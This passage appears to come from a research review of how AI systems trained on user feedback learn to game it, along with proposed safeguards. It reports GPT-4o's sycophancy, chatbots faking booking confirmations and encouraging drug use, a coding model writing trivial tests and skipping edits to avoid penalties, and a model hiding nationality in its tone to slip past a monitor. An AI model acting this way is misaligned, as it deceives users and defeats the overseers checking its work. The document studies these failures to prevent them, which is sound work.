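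A developer who tracks only one kind of reaction also has little evidence of why the reward went up. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds on Meta's approach but predicts several user behaviours over different periods. These predictions might show a developer that saying goodbye early earns the model hearts but also cuts conversations short.

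### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

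The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

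This early assessment, published a week after the release, doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. In a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more generally that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

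OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone, and the results were good. But the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to please the people who give ratings would score well on those ratings. Meta's trial had a similar limitation because it measured success by the reactions the chatbot had been trained to get.

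Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impressions against the good results from users. It went with the user results and later called that the wrong decision.

### Other causes of sycophancy

Models can become sycophantic without any user ratings, so it is harder to tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence about when the behaviour starts. One study found sycophancy in models before any feedback training, but a later check of OpenAI's models at that stage did not.

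*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that sycophancy about facts comes from a broader tendency to give too much weight to whatever is in the conversation. When a user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, models followed the source more often. A desire for approval would not explain this well, since a model seeking approval would be more likely to agree with the user.

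The instructions for an automated judge can also cause the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), researchers trained models on scores from such judges, without any user ratings. When the instructions described being supportive as validating or deferring to the user, training could make the models more agreeable.

These findings are evidence that user feedback doesn't cause all sycophancy, but they don't rule out thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reason one version of GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than the version before it. OpenAI says that each update involves new training after the initial stage, so the cause probably lies in that later training, which included the ratings as well as other changes.

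### Composer's clarifying questions

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learned mainly from what programmers did rather than from ratings. Jackson and colleagues report measures such as whether its edits stayed in the programmer's code and whether the programmer sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. In a comparison of versions, the training increased edit persistence by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%.

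A reward based on users' behaviour rather than their opinions can still be gamed, even though a programmer is unlikely to keep bad code out of politeness. Composer's invalid commands had already shown that a model can avoid a bad reward without doing better work, and Composer later found another way to do this. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written.

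Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the programmer keeps it and loses 1 point if she rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success earns −0.2 points on average, so asking a question scores better. These invented values work like the real rewards for Cursor's Tab feature, where holding back was often useful. A programmer who has asked Composer to fix a bug, however, is waiting for an edit.

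Jackson and colleagues wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The proportion of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if the team hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

They argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in a real product than in a simulation, because users who need to get work done will complain, so each attempt works like a bug report. This is a fair point about a model that stops editing code, but it is less reassuring about a chatbot that persuades people of something false, because those people may see nothing to complain about.

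### What users approve of in Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used automated classifiers to search for the risk that a user would come to believe something false, let Claude make moral judgements for them, or hand over personal decisions and actions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate theories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

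Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks got a thumbs up more often than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it wasn't only because people rate conversations about relationships more favorably than conversations about code.

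Approval looked different when the conversation contained signs that harm had actually happened:

| Sign of harm in the conversation | Approval compared with average |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user had adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really their own | Much lower |
| The user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and later felt the words weren't theirs. But people who have accepted a false belief usually don't know it is false, so they have nothing to regret. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that feedback can reveal faults, but only for faults that users notice before they rate.

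The study covers only people who chose to give a rating, and it can't show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Some people may rate an answer highly simply because they wanted help with a decision and got it. The classifiers also make mistakes.

The share of rated conversations with these risks grew during the period, and the researchers can't say why. Better models may make fewer basic errors, so fewer people use the thumbs button to complain about them and personal conversations make up more of the rated ones. If so, the mix of conversations a company gets feedback on could change a lot over the years, even if it keeps training on the same thumbs button.

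High approval also doesn't mean that Anthropic's training rewarded these conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model choose the best one. The chosen answers were about as harmful as the answers overall. That is better than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but this reward model wouldn't have corrected the problem.

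### Flattering advice

The Claude study only observed conversations, so it can't show whether flattering answers cause higher ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with two randomised experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. They tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

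In one experiment, 804 people imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight exchanges. The flattering version called their actions reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other called them unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
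|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (1–7) | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

The flattering chatbot both changed what people thought about their own behaviour and got better ratings. A later version of the study, with more than 2,400 participants, appeared in *Science* and is described in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). People called the flattering and critical chatbots objective equally often, perhaps because flattering answers can sound neutral. For example, one user had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, and the model's answer described the user as having a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

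The real-conflict experiment compared a chatbot that agreed with the user to one instructed to condemn the user, rather than to a neutral adviser, so some of the gap in ratings may come from people disliking unfair criticism. A chatbot that listened carefully and pointed out both sides might have scored higher than either. The experiment also can't show that people gave higher ratings because they had become surer of being right, since they may just have enjoyed the agreement.

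Still, a developer choosing between these two chatbots by quality ratings would pick the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models toward flattery, though they didn't train any models to test this.

### Influence or correlation?

The comparison in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* with users who never change also helps to sort these cases. If a behaviour would earn the same reward from such users, it exploits a correlation or a gap in the scoring. Otherwise, it depends on influencing the user.

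The false booking confirmations pass this test for influence, because they earn a thumbs up only if the user believes them. The advice that leads users to try something harmful also passes, since the reward depends on what they decide to do. The therapy and politics results differ because those simulated users already wanted support or agreement, and the model learned to supply it.

The model improved the user's experience if judged only by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even when it encouraged someone to take drugs. This is still feedback gaming, because developers collect those ratings to learn whether the help was good.

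| Case | Route to a higher reward | Evidence of influence on the rater |
|---|---|---|
| False booking confirmations | Changing the rater's beliefs | Yes, in simulated users |
| Advice that hides risks | Changing the rater's decisions and later mood | Yes, in simulated users |
| Support for harmful or extreme views | Giving raters what they already approve of | No |
| Meta's goodbyes | Imitating the moments when people give ratings | No, mainly a correlation in old data |
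| Meta's cheerful tone | A better experience or a better mood | Unclear |
| GPT-4o's flattery | A more pleasant answer, changed beliefs, or both | Plausible but not measured |
| Composer's invalid commands | Avoiding the record | No |
| Composer's clarifying questions | Changing which work gets judged | No |
| Approved Claude conversations with false beliefs | Changing the rater's beliefs | Signs of it, but no training on these ratings |
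| Cheng and colleagues' flattering advice | Changing the rater's beliefs, or pleasing her | Yes, in real people, but no training on these ratings |

The goodbyes from Meta's chatbot are a particularly clear case of correlation. During training, the chatbot got its reward from a model of past users, so no real person had to react to a goodbye. Goodbyes might have affected real users after release, for example by ending conversations at a pleasant moment, but training didn't depend on this.

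The flattery cases are harder to sort because an answer can please someone and change her mind at the same time. Meta's randomised trial could have helped separate these effects if the company had also asked a sample of users in each group a few factual questions, or how sure they were of being right in a recent argument. It could then have checked whether the version that got 28% more hearts also changed what people believed.

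## Safeguards in the training objective

When Cursor's team noticed that Composer was issuing invalid commands to avoid bad rewards, it changed the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this "patching" in *MONA* and point out that developers can only patch what they notice. A developer who doesn't know that silent correction raises the piano learner's ratings can't change the reward to prevent it. Several proposals therefore change the training objective in advance so that influencing the user isn't rewarded, even if nobody has noticed the influence.

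### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) uses a horizon of one step and adds an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be in the long run. The estimate can come from a person, another model or a handwritten rule, but it can't be based on how the action turns out.

For the piano program, the overseer could be a piano teacher who reviews each planned session, including any corrections. In the first session, teaching gets a rating of 4 and secret correction gets a 6, so a program that counted only that session's rating would choose secret correction. If the teacher adds 3 points for good fingering advice and none for secret correction, teaching scores 7 and secret correction still scores 6. The program can then choose teaching without counting future ratings, because the teacher has already planned ahead.

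The short horizon also removes the incentive to assign a week of dull scales so that the learner rates Sunday's tango more highly, and a sensible teacher wouldn't approve six evenings of scales. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a MONA system has an incentive to affect its current reward and approval, but not later ones.

The training method MONA was tested on three simulated tasks. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that those tests graded. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned a lower reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

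In another task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then make a decision using only the rewritten version. By design, nationality always predicted the right decision in the data, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It said a Welsh applicant had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had little money to spare. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality and were about as good as they could be without it.

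The third task was a small grid in which an agent could block a camera and score twice. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon was enough for the agent to behave well. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all, but it blocked the camera if the horizon was too long.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model would make from the rewritten application, and the model learned to pass nationality to the copy. A piano teacher who waited to see the learner's ratings before approving a session could bring back the same kind of problem.

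MONA doesn't prevent tricks that raise ratings immediately, which is a bigger weakness for user feedback. Silent correction raises the rating of the same session, and a flattering answer can get a thumbs up within seconds. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't solve sycophancy. The program would also have an incentive to plan sessions that merely impress the teacher.

MONA may also prevent a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The researchers cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they offered MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

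### No credit for changing the user

A developer could instead keep the long horizon but give no credit for reward that comes from changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it.

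The piano program can raise a rating for newness through two causal chains:

- The program finds an unfamiliar piece → the learner plays it → it differs from the music she knows → she gives a higher rating.
- The program assigns a week of scales → she expects less → an ordinary tango seems fresh → she gives a higher rating.

If the developer treats her expectations as delicate, the training objective uses the rating she would have given if those expectations had developed under some default, such as a normal mixture of pieces. She gives the tango a 6 after a dull week but would have given it a 4 after a mixed one, so the program gets credit for only 4 and gains nothing from the dull week.

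This is harder for felt skill. Secret correction and good teaching both raise the rating by improving the player's opinion of her playing. If the developer treats that opinion as delicate, the system gets no credit for either. The developer could instead block only the link from correction to the notes she hears, but anyone who knew to do that could simply switch the correction off.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants an ice cream. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. Under the new objective, the agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river anyway, even through the agent's own random mistake, the agent uses the short path.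 The objective removes the incentive to push but doesn't train the agent to avoid pushing by accident.

The researchers also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. To choose which recommenders to copy, they scored each one using readers' default tastes instead of their actual ones. They tried three defaults: the readers' original tastes, tastes that changed by a simple rule, and tastes that developed under random recommendations. All three slowed the change in readers' tastes with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time.

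None of them stopped the simulated readers' tastes from changing, because even random recommendations had a small effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove. A developer also needs a simulator or extra assumptions to estimate what would have happened by default, because experiments alone generally can't reveal this over several steps.

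### Penalising shifts in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to reduce the change itself, whether or not it is deliberate. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how users' tastes would change under a new recommender. They then train the recommender on simulated users, and its reward for each item adds up three scores:

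- how much the user likes the item now
- how much she would have liked it with her initial tastes
- how much she would have liked it with her "natural" tastes, meaning those she would have developed under random recommendations.

An item therefore does best if it would also please the person she used to be and the person she might otherwise have become.

To test this, the researchers simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. Users were more predictable in two regions of the circle, which gave recommenders a reason to move them there. These were the average scores over ten recommendations:

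| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender's choices scored highest by users' current tastes but slightly below zero by their initial tastes. The penalty largely fixed this, but it also cut the score for current tastes by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company might not. The penalised recommenders' higher total score doesn't show that users were better off, because those recommenders were trained to maximise that total.

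Those figures come from recommenders trained directly on the true simulated users. A real developer would have to train on the learned model of users, and the penalty also worked in that setting, where the total was 15.52 with it and 3.36 without it. But the learned model's estimate of the unpenalised total was 7.17, so its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly while making the worse one look much less harmful than it was.

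The hardest part is choosing the baseline. In January, the learner who has come to love Bartók gave him a 2 and folk songs a 5. By December, she gives him a 6 and folk songs a 4. Suppose her tastes wouldn't have changed without the program, so her January ratings count twice. Bartók then scores 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 and folk songs 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, so the program should send her back to folk songs. With the same numbers, the penalty would also return the listener with narrowed tastes to her old music, which may well be good for her.

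Random recommendations aren't a neutral baseline. If 80% of a service's music is tangos, a random selection will mostly expose a listener to tangos. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations moved users towards the region opposite the one that the unpenalised recommenders favoured. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use as the baseline the tastes people would develop if they could consider everything available, and they offer random recommendations only as an approximation.

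### Reward learning that the system cannot steer

Some systems must learn what a person wants while already working for her. Suppose the piano program asks the learner once whether she wants lessons or entertainment, then pursues whichever she names. It can get an average rating of 6 for entertainment but 4 for lessons. If she would say "entertainment" after a tiring session and "lessons" after an encouraging one, the program can determine its own goal by choosing when to ask, and it can get higher ratings by asking after a tiring session.

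*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls such a process *riggable* because the system's actions can change which reward function it expects to learn. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts that the system's actions can reveal but not change. The process would be uninfluenceable if, for example, the learner had written her goal on a form before the first session and the program had to follow the form.

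Preventing a system from changing the average outcome isn't enough. In one of the researchers' examples, a coin toss decides whether a system plays White or Black at chess, and it earns a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns a reward for losing. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is 50% either way, so the process isn't riggable. But the system will swap the rewards, because losing is much easier than winning.

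The researchers also trained agents on a small grid, where an agent could ask either of two parents whether it should become a banker or a doctor. The banker's goal was worth 10 points and the doctor's was worth 1. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. As long as it hadn't asked, it could treat each goal as 50% likely, so it went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 points by its own calculation but −0.1 by the doctor's goal.

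One safeguard is to define the goal by what would have happened if the system had behaved in some fixed way, or had never been switched on. In the grid experiment, the goal was based on the answer the mother would give if the agent went straight to her. An agent with this goal had no reason to avoid the question, and it learned to head for the doctor's stethoscope.

Fixing the goal in advance, like freezing the reward model, makes it harder for people to change their minds. If a learner decides six months later that she wants to play properly, the form still lists "entertainment" as her goal. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for plans like Silver and Sutton's that rely on users to correct the reward. Fixing the goal also doesn't ensure that the program measures it correctly. If the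 form lists "lessons" but the program is rewarded for how skilled the learner feels, it can still increase its reward by silently correcting her playing.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a related problem that arises when developers keep retraining a reward model on feedback about the policy's outputs. The policy can exploit errors in the reward model, and feedback on those outputs can reinforce the errors. The paper's method penalises the policy for steering the reward model's updates. It prevented alignment collapse in simple simulations and in training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. It probably wouldn't stop silent correction, because a reward model that predicts high ratings from a deceived learner isn't making an error.

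### Several objectives at once

A developer can also combine a reward for user feedback with other rewards, as Meta did when it trained its chatbot on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. The other rewards should penalize harmful ways of earning hearts. Han and colleagues, for example, relied on the safety reward to offset the heart predictor's bias against refusals, because filtering the training data had barely reduced that bias.

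In a weighted sum, though, a large gain in one score can make up for a loss in another. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and predicted hearts have a weight of 0.3, and the chatbot can answer a question properly or say a warm goodbye:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted hearts | Weighted sum | Hearts count only if helpfulness is at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
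| Needless goodbye | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The goodbye scores highest under the weighted sum but not under the rule in the last column, a simple version of the one Han and colleagues propose. They expect a helpfulness model would still rate a goodbye as helpful when the user is actually leaving, so the chatbot could earn hearts for those goodbyes.

The rule would also close a gap in Meta's training, because it requires scores for both hearts and helpfulness on the same reply. Meta had each reward model score replies to its own set of prompts, so a needless goodbye on the prompts scored for hearts was not penalized for being unhelpful.

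Han and colleagues left this rule for future work. It would depend heavily on the helpfulness score, which comes from annotators' choices. If annotators find flattering answers more helpful, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did, those answers will pass the threshold and also be rewarded for the hearts they receive.

### Mixing in reference data

To prevent winner lock-in, Wei and colleagues propose that the developer add *reference data*, a fixed set of outside examples, to the users' picks in every round of training.

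In their model, the new share of a style is a weighted average of its share in the reference data and its share among the users' picks. If tangos make up 60% of the piano program's pieces, the learner's choices alone would raise that to 62.4%. With half the weight on a reference set split evenly between tangos and waltzes, the new share is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.624 = 0.562.

The tangos' lead shrinks instead of growing. If her taste again moves halfway towards the new mixture each round, tangos make up about 50% of the pieces after ten rounds, compared with 94% without reference data. Her average reward ends at about 0.50 instead of 0.85, so a developer who looked only at ratings would probably remove the reference data.

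Her original preference for tangos has almost disappeared as well. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the outputs and tastes always settle at the same point, wherever they started. This prevents an early lead from deciding the outcome, but it also means the learner's original taste has no effect on where she ends up. Whoever chooses the reference data has a great deal of influence over where her taste settles.

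The proof requires so much reference data that, in the piano example, the learner's picks could make up no more than about 0.3% of the training data. Wei and colleagues say their limits are worst cases, and much less reference data was enough in practice. They retrained an image generator on images chosen by a simulated user who initially preferred aeroplanes. Without reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When 90% of the training data came from a balanced reference set, all ten kinds of image stayed close to equally common.

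They then tried to keep four kinds of image above 8% each as cheaply as possible, after assigning a cost to collecting each kind:

| Reference set | Share of training data | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 41,000 |
| Even | 80% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 65,600 |
| Chosen by their algorithm | 33% | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 44,043 |

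An even reference set with half the weight missed all four targets, although the same proportion works well in the piano example. The amount of reference data needed depends on how many kinds of output there are and how sharply users choose between them. The algorithm met the targets with less reference data by using more examples of the kinds at risk. However, someone still had to decide which kinds to protect and set the 8% minimum.

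### Safety data and model judges

Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards that a company could add to its existing training without knowing how users' tastes change. They used the same simulated users whose feedback had trained the chatbots to encourage drug use and lie about bookings.

The first safeguard, intended to preserve the model's original good behaviour, was to mix examples of safe and unsafe answers into every round of training. The examples came from two public datasets and made up as much as 75% of the training data. The therapy chatbot still learned to encourage harmful plans, and neither dataset helped much more than the other. But the extra data improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. A company that relied on those tests would have thought the model was safer, even though its behaviour towards susceptible users had hardly changed.

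The second safeguard was a judge, the language model GPT-4o-mini, which reviewed conversations before training and removed the harmful ones. A thumbs up for encouraging drug use would then have no effect. The researchers tried four versions:

- The judge answered a general question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful.
- It answered the same sort of question using a written set of principles.
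- It scored the harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed any conversation that scored above 2.
- It answered the general question, but the researchers kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do.

The judges often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and combining the advantages of the last two didn't help further. In most settings, the judges removed a large share of the conversations. They caught most of the blatant harm in the therapy and politics settings, but the models still learned harmful behaviour there from borderline conversations the judges let through.

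In the booking setting, the judge could see that the booking tool had failed, and its instructions explained that the user couldn't see this and that hiding such an error was deceptive. The filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This is arguably worse, because a user with a false confirmation will eventually discover the error, while one who gives up on the trip may never learn of it.

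A judge that reviewed the piano program's sessions could fail in the same way. It might remove every session with silent corrections, and the program might then learn to praise the learner or choose pieces she can already play.

### What each safeguard requires

Most of these methods require the developer to know something about the user that her ratings don't reveal. Meta's trial of weighted objectives was the only test that involved real users.

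| Safeguard | What the developer needs to know | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | Which actions will be good for her later, before seeing the results | Language models and a grid, without users |
| Path-specific objectives | Which parts of her state are delicate, and how they would have developed by default | Simulated readers |
| Preference-shift penalties | How she makes choices, how her tastes change, and which changes are safe | Simulated users |
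| Uninfluenceable reward learning | What she wants, or would have wanted, without the system's influence | A grid, without users |
| Weighted objectives | How helpful and safe an answer is, and how much each should count | Real users of Meta's chatbot |
| Hearts only for helpful answers | How helpful an answer has to be before hearts count | Not tested by Meta |
| Reference data | What range of outputs to preserve, and roughly how strongly users' choices affect it | Image and text generators with simulated choices |
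| Safety data | Nothing about the individual user | Simulated users |
| Model judges | What harm to her looks like, including subtle steering | Simulated users |

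## Safeguards in how ratings are collected and checked

If the piano learner gives herself a 6 for skill, the simplest check is to have her play the same piece on an ordinary piano, where the program can't correct anything. Other checks also compare a rating with something the system didn't shape. A developer can make these comparisons without knowing exactly how the system has been influencing people, but each one exposes only some kinds of influence. Playing the ordinary piano would reveal whether the program had been secretly correcting the learner, but not whether it had bored her for six evenings to make Sunday's tango seem fresh.

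### Sessions without help

A company can switch the program's help off in some sessions, since it can't send every learner to another piano. It should pick those sessions at random, because a program that picked them itself could choose days when the learner was playing well.

Such tests can contradict ratings and practice scores. In the experiment with Turkish students, only the exam without chatbots revealed that the ordinary chatbot had harmed learning. The study ended with a single exam, but a company would have to keep testing as its product changed.

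A single test gives only a rough estimate of a learner's accuracy. If she gets 60 of 100 notes right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and reducing that to 3 takes ten such tests. Mistakes cluster around hard bars, so the true margins are wider. Averages over thousands of learners are much more precise, so these tests are more useful to a company judging its program than to a learner judging herself.

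The test also makes the evening less pleasant for learners, and some may quit. It can even measure the wrong skill, since someone who will always have a spelling checker may not care how well she spells without one.

### Ratings after the result is known

Asking the learner again a week later would achieve little by itself, because she would still believe that she had played the clean notes herself. She needs new information, such as how she played at a recital.

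*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a training method in which raters see the outcome of an interaction before they judge it. A shopper who rates a sales chatbot straight after talking to it is partly rating her own forecast of how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that forecast more favourable by lying about the product. Waiting for real purchases to go wrong would be slow and unfair to shoppers, so a language model simulates what the shopper would buy and what she would get.

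The simulated product is based on the shop's own facts, not on what the chatbot said about them, so the chatbot can't make a simulated television better by exaggerating. The simulation may still contain errors.

In the main experiments, each simulated shopper needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three to choose from. The chatbot knew each product's price and eight of its features, and the shopper had to ask about them. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes, while the researchers trained smaller models as chatbots on 10,000 comparisons between conversations. In one version, the shopper compared the conversations without learning how the purchases turned out. In another, called partial hindsight, the shopper first learned whether the purchased product met the requirement.

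The researchers also gave each conversation a usefulness score, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. If the shop has two suitable 8K televisions, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

A chatbot based on Llama-2-7B learned from immediate feedback to claim features that products didn't have. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the shoppers must have bought something unsuitable. Training with partial hindsight gave a rating of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. Simulating the outcomes with the chatbot's own small model was less accurate but still gave a true utility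 of 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
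|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. This is unusually direct evidence from real people that later ratings can reveal a problem that earlier ones miss. However, the products were imaginary and the study took about five minutes, so participants' "hindsight" came from reading a line on a screen rather than from using a product that disappointed them.

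Partial hindsight also let some false claims go undetected. In one simulated conversation, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The shopper would find that her dishwasher had adjustable racks and be satisfied, because she never learned about the cheaper one.

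It is also hard to decide how long to wait before asking for a rating. Liang and colleagues prove that a person's judgement gets closer to the ideal one as they see more of the consequences. If each step counts for 95% as much as the one before, someone who sees 20 steps ahead can still miss up to 34% of the possible difference between two outcomes, while someone who sees 60 steps misses at most 4%. But fewer people answer after a long wait, and the system has more time to influence those who do. For example, Bob, the man who came to believe conspiracy theories, would have approved of them more warmly after a year.

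### Judges who weren't there

A piano teacher who never used the program could listen to recordings of the keys the learner actually pressed. The company could mix recordings from different months and remove the dates so she wouldn't know which ones ought to sound better. The program's secret corrections would be unlikely to mislead her, and she wouldn't receive its compliments.

Some companies already ask outsiders to judge conversations they weren't part of. According to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on scoring guides for long conversations. However, outside judges are expensive, and they can share users' weaknesses. For example, they may also like flattering answers. They are also better at judging skill than enjoyment, because they can't overrule a user about whether she enjoyed a session.

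An outside judge of novelty has to search for earlier sources as well as listen. Gupta and Pruthi's specialists found the sources of some research ideas only because they went looking for them, and such a search takes an expert's time for every idea. Checking a piece against the learner's own history takes much less work, but it wouldn't detect a lightly altered study from the 1840s.

### Random surveys in a recommender

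Showing users a predicted score pulls their ratings towards it, and asking at a well-chosen moment can raise them, so the policy shouldn't control the prediction shown or the timing. The company can ask for ratings at random times, without showing a predicted score.

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, describes a large recommendation service that chose its survey questions in roughly this way. The researchers, most of them at Google, showed surveys uniformly to all users. Each survey asked the user to rate, from 1 to 5, an item sampled from those they had recently watched or read.

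The surveys showed differences in satisfaction that behaviour didn't. In more than two million rated interactions, people who finished a larger share of an item tended to rate it higher, but people who finished the same share often gave it very different ratings.

Only about 2% of people answered, so the team trained a model to predict the probability that a user would give each item a 4 or 5. The recommender's reward was its usual engagement reward multiplied by that probability, or zero if the probability was below 0.75.

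Suppose engagement is measured in minutes watched, and a user would watch a sensational video for 10 minutes or a good documentary for 6. The model predicts a 60% chance that the sensational video will satisfy her and a 90% chance that the documentary will.

| Reward | Sensational video | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 10 | 6 |
| Minutes × probability | 6 | 5.4 |
| The same, with the 0.75 threshold | 0 | 5.4 |

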